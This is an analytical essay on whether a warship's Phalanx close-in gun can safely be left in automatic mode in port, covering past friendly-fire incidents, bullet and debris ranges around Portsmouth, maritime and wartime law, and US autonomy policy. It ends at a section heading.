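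The gun's makers added a camera and a person to deal with slow targets. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a set of slides from the manufacturer Raytheon, lists fast missiles and aircraft under the gun's primary mission, and boats, helicopters and slow aircraft under the added "surface mode". The slides also list a jet ski, small propeller aircraft and a swimmer among the objects used in trials, so the equipment itself can handle targets much slower than a missile.

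Martin was promoting the land-based version of Phalanx, and the slides list slow civilian aircraft among the threats a site's defences must be able to defeat, presumably because an attacker could fly one. A gun on land also has friendly aircraft around it all the time. The slides call for "no-engage sectors", directions in which the gun will not fire, and offer a radar with identification friend or foe as an optional extra. A ship in port could in principle set a no-engage sector towards the local runway, but the gun would then not fire at a missile coming from that direction. The sector would also have to be reset at every berth, because the direction of the runway would change.

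### The gun that fired at chaff

In the publicly known cases of a Phalanx firing at the wrong thing, the ships were at sea. During a 1989 exercise, the gun on the USS El Paso re-engaged a falling target drone and hit another ship. The best-known other case in automatic mode happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when the American battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions off Kuwait with the frigate Jarrett two to three miles away. Missouri fired chaff, strips of reflective material that draw a missile's radar away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx fired a burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

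The Defense Department's account, in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, confirms that the gun was in automatic mode and says it "malfunctioned". Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Nobody was hurt, though one round went through thin metal high on the superstructure and through a guest cabin.

Accounts differ on what was happening at the time. GulfLINK places the burst during the engagement in which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In this version, the crew of another British destroyer, Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably coming. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Jarrett's gun had not fired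 during the real attack that morning because the missile was out of range.

The War Zone's account is more detailed. GulfLINK's may give the sequence of events less carefully, because it focused mainly on who might have been exposed to depleted uranium. If The War Zone is right, there was no missile. People mistook smoke for a launch, and the gun then mistook the decoy for a missile.

Neither account explains how chaff passed the threat test. A dispersed chaff cloud drifts with the wind, perhaps at 10 m/s, so any minimum speed suited to missiles should exclude it. Its direction may have contributed. The War Zone reports that the chaff fell between the two ships, so it had moved from Missouri towards Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun would have classified it as approaching. But this does not explain how something so slow passed the test. Either the minimum speed was very low or, as GulfLINK's wording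 implies, the gun malfunctioned.

Jarrett's gun fired at something that its minimum-speed filter should have rejected. The same filter is supposed to stop a gun in harbour from firing at a landing airliner. One unexplained wartime burst is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, but it is reason to doubt that the filter alone would protect passenger aircraft.

### The aircraft that towed the target

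On 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder attack jet instead of the target the jet was towing. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up.

The A-6 was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots (175 m/s), according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. It was towing the target on a cable, so both approached the ship at the same speed and on the same course. Any speed limits that let the gun fire at the target would also have let it fire at the jet. The crew therefore had to wait until the jet had passed and was moving away before firing at the target.

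The time they had depends on the length of the cable, which is disputed. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind the jet, so it would have followed 23 seconds later. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an entry based on unofficial sources, gives 5.5 to 6 km, or a little over 30 seconds. A Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 m long, which would have put the target just over half a second behind the jet. That is too short for anyone to wait for the jet to pass and then give an order. The longer figures seem more likely for a live-fire exercise.

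The Japanese inquiry into the accident found in October that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The day after the accident, the newspaper's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) had reported a Japanese navy official's suggestion that a mechanical problem was to blame.

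According to NavWeaps, the gun was also in manual control. The newspaper reports do not give the mode, but an order to fire is consistent with manual control. If NavWeaps is right, manual mode worked as designed but did not protect the aircraft, because the computer picked the wrong one of two objects and a person approved the shot without checking.

Similar mistakes have happened with less automated guns. The NavWeaps history gives a first-hand account of a 1967 incident on an American destroyer, when the radar that aimed the ship's 5-inch guns locked on to an aircraft's tow cable and began to follow it towards the aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along, and the shaken aircrew flew home. Operators had been warned that the radar tended to do this.

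### When people misidentify the aircraft

In the worst case of mistaken identity by a modern warship, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship used long-range Standard missiles, which were fired on the captain's order and not automatically.

The Airbus took off from an airfield that both airliners and Iranian fighters used, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces the errors made during its seven-minute flight. A sailor read a military identification signal, which the Airbus was not sending, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. He had left the identification equipment aimed at the area around the airfield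 as the Airbus flew on, so it may have picked up a different aircraft on the ground or nearby. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

Then, with the aircraft 12 to 15 miles away, another sailor reported that it was descending. It was in fact above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, and the Aegis combat system had recorded accurate data. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, and the investigators could not explain why. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

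In an endorsement attached to the report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed. He added that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained "a matter for human judgment". The crew therefore had accurate measurements but had to decide what they meant.

The chairman argued that the mistakes probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and it was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. He concluded that the captain had acted reasonably. This defence came from the captain's own superiors, and anyone who thinks a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait would dispute it. If the chairman was right, the case for human approval is even weaker, because a captain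 with correct information would also have fired.

In a similar case in December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. This time the investigators did not excuse the commanding officer, finding the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*.

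Both crews expected an attack, and this affected how they interpreted an ambiguous contact. A sailor on watch in a peaceful home port expects airliners and would probably refuse a recommendation to fire at one. The risk is greatest after a warning, when the crew has reason to load the gun and the airport may still be open. The chairman noted that operating close to an airfield severely reduces the advantages of Aegis, because its long-range radar cannot give early warning of an aircraft that takes off nearby. The captain of Vincennes had a little under five minutes to decide. An operator with a Phalanx in manual mode would have about 86 seconds to decide whether to fire at the landing airliner.

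## Where do the bullets and the wreckage go?

A Phalanx that correctly identifies a missile can still do harm in a port. Most of its bullets miss and fly on until they hit something else. If the gun destroys the missile, the pieces keep moving towards the ship.

### How far a bullet can travel

The bullets leave the barrels at 1,113 m/s, more than three times the speed of sound. NavWeaps lists the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 m and the farthest a bullet can travel as 5,500 m, with the barrels raised to 45 degrees. A circle with a radius of 1.5 km covers about 7 square km and one with a radius of 5.5 km covers about 95, so about 93% of the area a bullet could reach lies beyond the gun's effective range.

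That share depends on the useful range assumed. NavWeaps also reports that the 1988 version engages targets at 3,600 m. The National Research Council gives a range of 5 km but rates the gun's effectiveness as low beyond "a few kilometers". If the useful range were 3.6 km, 57% of the area would still lie outside it.

The 5.5 km figure may be too low. The bullet is a metal dart 12.75 mm across, almost as wide as a .50-calibre machine-gun bullet, whose maximum range is usually given as about 6.8 km. The Phalanx dart is denser and faster, so it should fly farther. The newest round, the Mk 244, has a dart about 50% heavier and leaves the gun about 15% faster, according to Naval Gazing. At a range of 7 km, the area would be 154 square km.

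Before armed forces fire live ammunition in training, they clear a danger area based on how far the rounds can fly and ricochet. The official danger area for Phalanx would settle how far its rounds are dangerous, but no navy seems to have published the one it uses.

### Why most bullets miss

In January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. Carl Schuster, a former U.S. Navy captain quoted in Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, estimated that the gun fired for two to three seconds. At 75 rounds a second, that is 150 to 225 bullets for one missile. The original version of the gun could fire continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100. The National Research Council lists a burst of 500, which would take almost seven seconds.

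Many of these bullets miss because the gun corrects its aim based on bullets it has already fired. A bullet takes at least 1.3 seconds to travel 1.5 km, and the gun fires about 100 more in that time. The computer can predict a miss and correct the aim before the bullet arrives, but each correction comes too late for the bullets already in the air.

The gun's deliberate scatter causes more misses. The size of the scatter is not public, but suppose the bullets spread over a circle 3 m across at 1.5 km, and the missile is 35 cm across, about the width of a French Exocet. The missile, seen from the front, fills about 1.4% of the circle (0.35 ÷ 3, squared). A burst of 200 bullets would then score about three hits with perfect aim, and the other 197 would fly on. At 500 m the circle is only 1 m across and the missile fills 12% of it, so the gun hits more often as the missile gets closer.

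A few hits may not be enough to stop a missile, which is one reason the gun fires long bursts. The National Research Council considers detonating the warhead the only effective way for the gun to stop a missile at short range. According to Naval Gazing, the dart does this by setting off the fuse, which is a small part of an already small target. One of the blog's readers disagreed, thinking the shock of hitting the main charge would detonate it.

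The missed bullets stay fairly close together. With the same scatter, the stream would be about 11 m wide at 5.5 km, though the barrels move to follow the target, which would stretch the pattern into a longer strip. A single burst might hit one street or one ship, which could be anywhere in the 95 square km.

### What a dart does when it lands

A Phalanx cartridge holds a dart in a sabot, a light sleeve that falls away just outside the muzzle. The first darts were depleted uranium, the dense metal left over from enriching uranium. According to NavWeaps, the Navy changed to tungsten in 1988 to expose crews to less radiation and do less harm to the environment. Neither kind contains explosive, so a dart that misses comes down whole. For this reason, the land-based version fires shells that destroy themselves in flight.

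Ships keep the solid dart because it is better at piercing the hardened nose of a missile's warhead. They may also carry explosive shells for use against boats. Naval Gazing mentions a report that ships now load half darts and half shells, but it found only darts in recent photographs.

NavWeaps gives the weight of the older projectile as 0.10 kg, which may include the sabot. A projectile of that weight leaves the muzzle with about 62,000 joules of energy (½ × 0.10 × 1,113²), as much as a one-tonne car at 40 km/h. Air resistance removes most of this over several kilometres. A dart of the same weight falling point first would reach a steady speed of very roughly 200 m/s, with 2,000 joules left, about the energy of a Kalashnikov bullet at the muzzle. A tumbling dart might fall at 50 m/s with 125 joules. Either could kill, since by an old military rule of thumb 80 joules is enough to put a person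 out of action.

The best public evidence of what the darts do at a distance comes from the battleship Missouri, where one went through thin metal and a cabin after flying two to three miles. Such a dart would probably go through a roof or a car door. It might also pierce a fuel tank, but a leak seems more likely than an explosion because the dart carries no explosive and ships' diesel fuel is hard to ignite.

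### The drone that kept falling

On 11 October 1989, during an exercise in the Atlantic about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia, the American cargo ship El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell, still treating it as a threat. Bullets struck the bridge of the assault ship Iwo Jima, which was also in the exercise, killing its navigator, a 32-year-old lieutenant commander, and injuring another sailor.

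El Paso's gun was firing at its intended target. A falling drone can still be moving towards the ship at high speed, so it may keep meeting the threat test until the radar data show that it is destroyed. The barrels follow it down and end up pointing at the horizon, where other ships are. This is the most likely explanation, though the public accounts do not give the distance between the ships or the position of the drone.

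The gun fires regardless of what is behind a target, so the crews have to keep that space clear. In an open-ocean exercise they can do this by positioning the ships carefully, but on this occasion they failed to. In a harbour they could not clear it, because a target low over the water nearly always has a ship or building behind it.

### Wreckage

The frigate Antrim shot down a drone with its Phalanx at close range on 10 February 1983, during an exercise off the American East Coast. The wreckage bounced off the sea and hit the ship, and the drone's remaining fuel started a fire. A civilian instructor on board died.

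The hazard is older than automatic guns. In May 1953, anti-aircraft fire hit a target drone near the American carrier Wright at 1,500 feet and again at 600 feet. The drone went out of control, crashed into a catwalk beside the flight deck and exploded, killing three men and injuring four, according to Korean War Educator's *Target Drone Crash* (1953).

Wreckage reaches the ship because hitting a missile does little to slow it down. Pieces of a missile flying at 300 m/s, 5 m above the water, take about a second to fall and travel up to 300 m in that time. From 50 m up they take about three seconds and could travel 900 m, though air resistance quickly slows the lighter ones. Schuster told Lendon that large chunks can fly up to 500 m, and that from about 200 m they can go through the unarmoured parts of a ship. He estimated that about 2% of the debris from a subsonic missile like the one Gravely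 shot down might reach the ship, compared with up to 70% from a supersonic or ballistic missile. These are one analyst's figures, but the 200 m distance is close to the Navy's original specification for Phalanx, which Naval Gazing gives as a keep-out range of 230 yards (210 m).

An intact airframe can damage a ship even without a warhead. In November 2013, a malfunctioning target drone flew into the American cruiser Chancellorsville off southern California and broke through its hull. Claims Journal (2014) puts the damage at $30 million and reports that two sailors had minor injuries. The Navy's investigation blamed both human error and the control system, and it recommended action against the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop the drone. Drones of this type weigh 249 kg and can reach 900 km/h, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2013). At that speed, one has about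 7.8 megajoules of kinetic energy, equal to that of 125 Phalanx bullets leaving the muzzle.

Wreckage that falls short of a ship at sea lands in the water, but when the ship is at a pier, the last few hundred metres of the missile's path may cross a ferry route, a row of moored ships or a street. Firing at a real missile would still usually do less harm than letting an intact missile with a live warhead hit a ship full of people. Shooting it down farther out would be better, provided it was still over the sea. The U.S. Navy has developed longer-range defensive missiles partly because wreckage became a bigger problem as anti-ship missiles got faster.

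### What is within range at Portsmouth

Warships at Portsmouth berth beside the city centre. The table gives approximate straight-line distances from the dry dock of HMS Victory, the museum ship inside the naval base. A ship at one of the outer jetties would be a few hundred metres nearer to some of these places and farther from others.

| Place | Distance | Within 1.5 km effective range? | Within 5.5 km maximum range? |
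|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring warships and dockside cranes | Under 0.5 km | Yes | Yes |
| Gunwharf Quays, a waterside shopping centre | 0.7 km | Yes | Yes |
| Gosport waterfront, across the harbour | 1 km | Yes | Yes |
| Naval fuel depot at Gosport | 1–1.5 km | Yes | Yes |
| International ferry port | 2 km | No | Yes |
| Fratton Park football ground | 3 km | No | Yes |
| Naval ammunition depot, upper harbour | 3–4 km | No | Yes |
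| Queen Alexandra Hospital | 6 km | No | No |

Most of Portsmouth is on Portsea Island, where roughly 150,000 people live, and nearly all of the island is within 5.5 km of the dry dock. The hospital is just outside that distance but within range if the darts fly 7 km. Portsmouth has no large gas terminal, but the Spanish naval base at Cartagena has one about 4 km away.

The risk to people can be estimated with a rough calculation. Portsmouth has about 5,000 residents per square km. If each exposes half a square metre to a falling bullet, together they cover 0.25% of the ground. A burst of 200 bullets landing at random in the city would then hit one person every two bursts on average, assuming that roofs offer no protection. If roofs stopped every bullet and one resident in ten was outdoors, the average would fall to one person every 20 bursts. A single burst would probably kill nobody, and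 the two rounds that Lake Erie fired in Pearl Harbor were very unlikely to kill anyone. But a gun left in automatic mode for months could fire more than once, and a burst over a football crowd would be far worse than the average.

### Low shots and blocked directions

The angle of the barrels determines how much of that area is at risk. Suppose the gun is 15 m above the water and fires at a missile that is 1.5 km away and flying 5 m above the surface. The barrels are then almost level, and the bullets that miss hit the water less than 2 km from the ship. That shrinks the area at risk from about 95 square km to about 11. Some bullets would go farther, because they meet the water at an angle of only about one degree and can skip off it.

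Low shots are more dangerous close to the ship. The darts still have much of their muzzle speed, and they fly at the height of ships' bridges and upstairs windows. Buildings and moored ships would stop some of them, endangering the people inside. The buildings would also block the gun's radar, so the gun might not detect a low missile coming over the town until it cleared the last roofs.

Higher targets spread the danger over a wider area. The barrels have to point about 18 degrees above the horizon to hit a drone 500 m up and 1.5 km away. Bullets that miss would clear every nearby roof and crane and come down several kilometres away. They would be moving more slowly by then, but the people they fell on might not know that a ship had fired.

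Blocking the gun from firing in some directions helps only a little. Phalanx can turn about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a 60-degree gap behind the mount. The stops that protect its own ship are not designed to protect a ship at the next berth. A crew could set no-engage sectors towards the town. But at Portsmouth, a ship at the naval base has 2 km of open water only to the north-west, up the harbour towards the ammunition depot, and to the south, through the harbour entrance. The entrance is about 200 m wide and 1.4 km away, so it takes up about 8 degrees of the horizon. If the crew blocked every other direction, most of the horizon would be undefended.

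## What do law and military rules require of a warship in port?

No treaty in force specifies which mode a ship's guns must be in. The Red Cross has proposed rules for autonomous weapons, and governments have discussed them at the United Nations without agreeing on a treaty. The captain, who controls whether the ship may fire automatically, therefore follows more general rules. These depend on whether the ship is at home in peacetime, visiting a foreign port, or in port during a war.

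### A home port in peacetime

In its own country's ports, a warship is subject to national law and its navy's orders, such as the American weapon postures and the British explosives code. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) does not regulate how a navy keeps its guns in its own harbours. A captain who broke the navy's orders would answer to superiors. A foreign government would have a claim only if its citizens or property were harmed.

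Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, including those near a port. Governments agreed to add it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The article concerns the use of weapons, so a ship would not break it merely by leaving a gun in automatic mode. If the gun then shot down an airliner, the ship's government would be responsible even though a computer had chosen the target, because a state answers for what its armed forces do.

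Iran relied partly on this convention when it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

### A visit to a foreign port

A port is part of the host country's internal waters, where the host has full sovereignty. A foreign warship generally needs the host's consent to enter, which governments usually arrange through diplomatic clearance, and the host can attach conditions. For example, under New Zealand's nuclear-free zone act of 1987, the prime minister may approve a foreign warship's visit only if satisfied that the ship will not be carrying nuclear explosives.

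A host could also require visitors to unload their automatic guns or switch off their radars. Governments rarely publish the terms of individual visits, so it is unclear how often hosts do this. The British explosives code is the nearest published example of a dockyard rule on loaded guns. A naval base could presumably require visiting ships to follow the same terms as a condition of getting a berth.

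On its way into port, the ship crosses the host's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. It has a right of innocent passage there, meaning it may pass as long as it does not threaten the host's peace, good order or security. Article 19 of the Law of the Sea Convention lists activities that make passage non-innocent, including threats of force and "any exercise or practice with weapons of any kind". Test-firing a Phalanx would clearly count. Having the gun in automatic mode is not on the list, but people ashore might see it as a threat if it swung round to follow a police helicopter.

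In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice considered how ready to fight a passing warship may be. Albanian guns had fired at British cruisers in May 1946, so when Britain sent four warships through the channel that October, their crews were at action stations. The court accepted this as a reasonable precaution and found the passage innocent. It also noted evidence that the ships' guns were unloaded and pointing fore and aft, their normal position in peacetime. A Phalanx in automatic mode is loaded and turns by itself, so the judgment supports keeping a crew alert more clearly than leaving an automatic gun live.

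The host has little power to check the gun once the ship is alongside. Article 32 preserves warships' immunity, so local officials cannot board one to inspect it or enforce local law without the captain's permission. In 2012, Ghana detained the Argentine naval training ship Libertad in the port of Tema over a debt claim, and port officials tried to board the ship and move it by force. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release it, stating that a warship's immunity extends to internal waters.

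If a visiting warship ignores local rules, the host's main remedy is to make it leave. In the territorial sea, the host can do this under Article 30 of the Convention, and in port it can withdraw its consent to the visit. Article 31 makes the ship's own state responsible for loss or damage to the coastal state, intended or not, when the ship breaks the rules on passage, the Convention or other international law. Because Article 31 is in the Convention's territorial sea section, a claim over shots fired at a pier might rest instead on the general law of state responsibility, with much the same result.

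Allies often agree in advance who will pay. Under the NATO Status of Forces Agreement (1951), when a visiting force alone is responsible for harm to third parties, its government pays 75% of the compensation and the host pays 25%. If an American warship's gun injured people in Gosport and they were awarded £10 million, the United States would pay £7.5 million and Britain £2.5 million. The formula might not cover damaged houses, because the agreement excludes property claims that arise from the "operation of a ship", which could include firing its gun.

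The United States, Turkey, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Law of the Sea Convention. The American government has accepted the convention's navigation rules as customary law since 1983, so American ships should follow the same passage rules in practice.

### A port in a war zone

The most detailed treaty rules on protecting civilians in wartime are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). It has more than 170 parties, including Britain, France, China, Russia and Japan, but not the United States, India, Turkey, Israel, Iran or Pakistan. The American military still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, so being outside the treaty affects the details of its obligations more than the basic duty.

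Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", and applies the rules to fighting at sea that may affect civilians on land. Firing a Phalanx at a missile over a town therefore seems to be an attack in the legal sense, even though its only purpose is to save the ship.

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that keep incidental harm to civilians low, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. For purely naval and air operations, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", which most readers take to be slightly less demanding.

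Little of this is feasible once the gun is about to fire, so the captain has to meet most of the duty beforehand, by choosing the right settings. Someone ashore can also close the airport or tell the ship which flights to expect. The duty to verify is the hardest to meet in automatic mode, because the threat test does not identify aircraft. If a captain left the gun in automatic while airliners were landing nearby, and an operator could have watched the screen instead, it would be hard to argue that the captain had done everything feasible.

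The rule against excessive harm is unlikely to forbid firing at a real missile. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for Portsmouth, one burst would hit between 0.05 and 0.5 people on average. A missile that reached a ship with 200 people on board could kill dozens, and one that missed the ship could hit the town. The comparison would be different for a cheap drone that posed little danger to the ship.

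Article 57's application is less certain when a ship is in its own country. The people endangered by its gunfire would be the state's own citizens, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules on attacks protect them. Article 58 does apply, because it covers civilians under a state's own control. It requires the state, "to the maximum extent feasible", to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, to try to move civilians away from military objectives, and to take other necessary precautions.

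A warship is a military objective, so article 58 applies first to where the ship berths. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. On that reading, moving the Portsmouth naval base would not be feasible, but sending its ships to sea when an attack seemed likely might be. If the ships stayed, the article would not settle whether to leave their guns on, because the bullets could hit the town but the guns might also stop a missile that would otherwise hit it.

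A warship from a country at war may also enter a neutral port. Hague Convention XIII (1907) forbids hostile acts in neutral waters and generally limits such a ship's stay to 24 hours. If the ship's automatic gun fired there by mistake, this could violate the neutral country's rights even if nobody was hurt. Firing to stop an actual attack would be easier to justify legally.

### The right of self-defence

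Rules of engagement are orders that set out when military units may use force. Most are secret, but the United States has published part of its Standing Rules of Engagement (2005). Under these rules, a unit commander always has the "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. The force used in response must be necessary and proportionate, and commanders should try to defuse the situation if time allows.

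These rules apply mainly outside American territory. In an American port, routine security comes under separate Standing Rules for the Use of Force, which also preserve unit self-defence. So an American captain has a duty to defend the ship in both American and foreign ports.

This duty is the strongest legal argument for leaving the gun on, but it does not require automatic mode. The captain chooses how to defend the ship, and in a quiet port might reasonably rely on guards, patrol boats and warnings from shore. The duty becomes more demanding when an attack is likely. A captain who had good reason to expect a missile, and who had a working gun that could stop it, would have to explain why the gun was off.

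Automatic fire fits poorly with these definitions because hostile intent is a judgement about what someone is about to do, and the gun measures only movement. By choosing automatic mode, the captain in effect decides beforehand that anything meeting the speed and course conditions is an attack. That assumption is sensible during a missile raid in open sea but poor when the ship is beneath an airport's approach path.

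### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, describes the 2023 version as the first major update (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). The directive does not mention ports, but it requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

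A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters service. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must select and engage "materiel targets" to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It may defend platforms with people on board, among other things. Phalanx on a crewed warship fits this description closely. Materiel means equipment, which in military usage includes aircraft, so the exemption probably extends to guns that can fire at crewed aircraft.

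The exemption removes only the senior review. The directive still requires testing, training and tactics to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what its commander and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Phalanx engagements are short and close to the ship, which helps meet this requirement, but the published threat test doesn't depend on whether the ship is in a harbour. If a captain intends the gun not to fire in port, the crew has to switch it to manual mode or disable it.

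Supervision is also harder to rely on beside a town. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If an operator takes 1.5 seconds after the first shot to notice a mistake and press the override, a gun firing 75 rounds a second will have fired about 112 rounds. Most of those would fall harmlessly into the water at sea, but in port the same delay could cause unacceptable damage, so the operator would need to intervene before the first shot.

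Commanders must also use these weapons in ways consistent with their design and testing. This may be a problem for Phalanx at a pier, since Rzemien and Roulette could not make predictions for the older radar that close to land. No later tests of automatic mode in those conditions are public, and if there have been none, using it there would be hard to reconcile with the directive.

However, the directive requires only that the risk be acceptable, not that it be as low as possible. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission, and it rejects doing so "by never engaging targets". The acceptable level presumably depends on the threat. In a peaceful home port, automatic fire contributes almost nothing to the mission, so even a small risk to an airliner is hard to justify.

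The directive's most relevant provision for ships in port requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, rules of engagement and "weapon system safety rules". These safety rules are official instructions for preventing accidents. If a navy's safety rules require crews to remove ammunition or firing devices in port, a crew that ignores them also breaches the directive.

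### The 2026 revision

The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. He gave the order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the military's use of AI while keeping it controllable and under the chain of command. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in late July (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

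Some members of Congress worry that a quick revision could weaken the safeguards. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, while the House version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass the Senate provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

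The revision may have little effect on Phalanx in port. The debate is mainly about newer AI systems, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that the Pentagon should restrict defensive guns on crewed ships. Changes to the testing rules could affect these guns, but a navy's orders on ammunition and firing keys would still apply unless the navy changed those too.

### Which rules require automatic mode to be off

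Very few of these rules would by themselves force a crew to switch off automatic mode. No court appears to have ruled on a close-in gun in port, so the table gives the most likely reading of each rule.

| Rule | When it applies | Does it require automatic mode to be off? |
|---|---|---|
| Navy orders to remove ammunition or firing devices | Mainly home ports in peacetime | In effect yes, because the gun cannot fire |
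| Conditions set by the host | Foreign visits | Only if the host asks for it |
| Innocent passage (article 19) | On the way into a foreign port | No, but test-firing is forbidden |
| State responsibility for damage (article 31) | Foreign visits | No, but it makes switching off prudent |
| Ban on using weapons against civil aircraft | Peacetime, near any port | No, but it makes switching off prudent |
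| Precautions in attack (article 57) | War | Possibly, if civil aircraft are nearby and manual control is feasible |
| Precautions against attacks (article 58) | War | No, and it may favour moving the ship |
| American rules of engagement | Any port | No, and they favour keeping defences ready when an attack is likely |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | American weapons anywhere | Not directly, but crews must follow safety rules |

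The orders in the first row are the firmest, but article 57 is the only rule in the table that might require a captain to turn off automatic fire specifically because the computer could choose the wrong target. Even then, the captain could leave the gun loaded in manual mode and switch it back to automatic once the airport had closed.

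## What has it cost to leave the gun off?

Missiles have hit two warships that carried a Phalanx but had automatic defences switched off: the American frigate Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette Hanit in 2006. Both ships were at sea, and the attacks killed 41 sailors in total. In 2000, attackers struck the American destroyer Cole in port, but they used a small boat full of explosives, which is a very different target from a missile.

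### The attack on the Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf. Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. That evening, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at Stark, an attack Iraq later called a mistake. The times below come from the inquiry report released by the U.S. Navy (2018). The launch distances come from Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a blog post based on a book about the attack.

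| Time | Distance of the jet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 nautical miles | Stark's own radar finds the jet, after the captain asks why it has not |
| 21:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to radio a warning, and the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | 32.5 | The jet turns towards Stark, and nobody in the combat information centre notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The jet fires its first missile; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
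| 21:08 | 15.5 | The jet fires its second missile; Stark radios two warnings and a sailor goes to arm the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | About 10 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

At 300 m/s, the first missile took about 140 seconds to cover 22.5 nautical miles (42 km). A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon when the jet fired, but at first thought it was something on the surface. He later reported an inbound missile, but his report reached only the bridge and not the officer directing the defence. The sailor who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and had not come back.

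Stark fired nothing. The attack killed 37 of its crew, and the Navy's first estimate of the repair cost was $142 million.

One of the ship's warning devices, an electronic sensor that could detect the radar in a missile's nose, was also partly off. Its operator had silenced the audible alarm, saying it went off too easily, according to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association that publishes on naval affairs.

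### Manual or standby?

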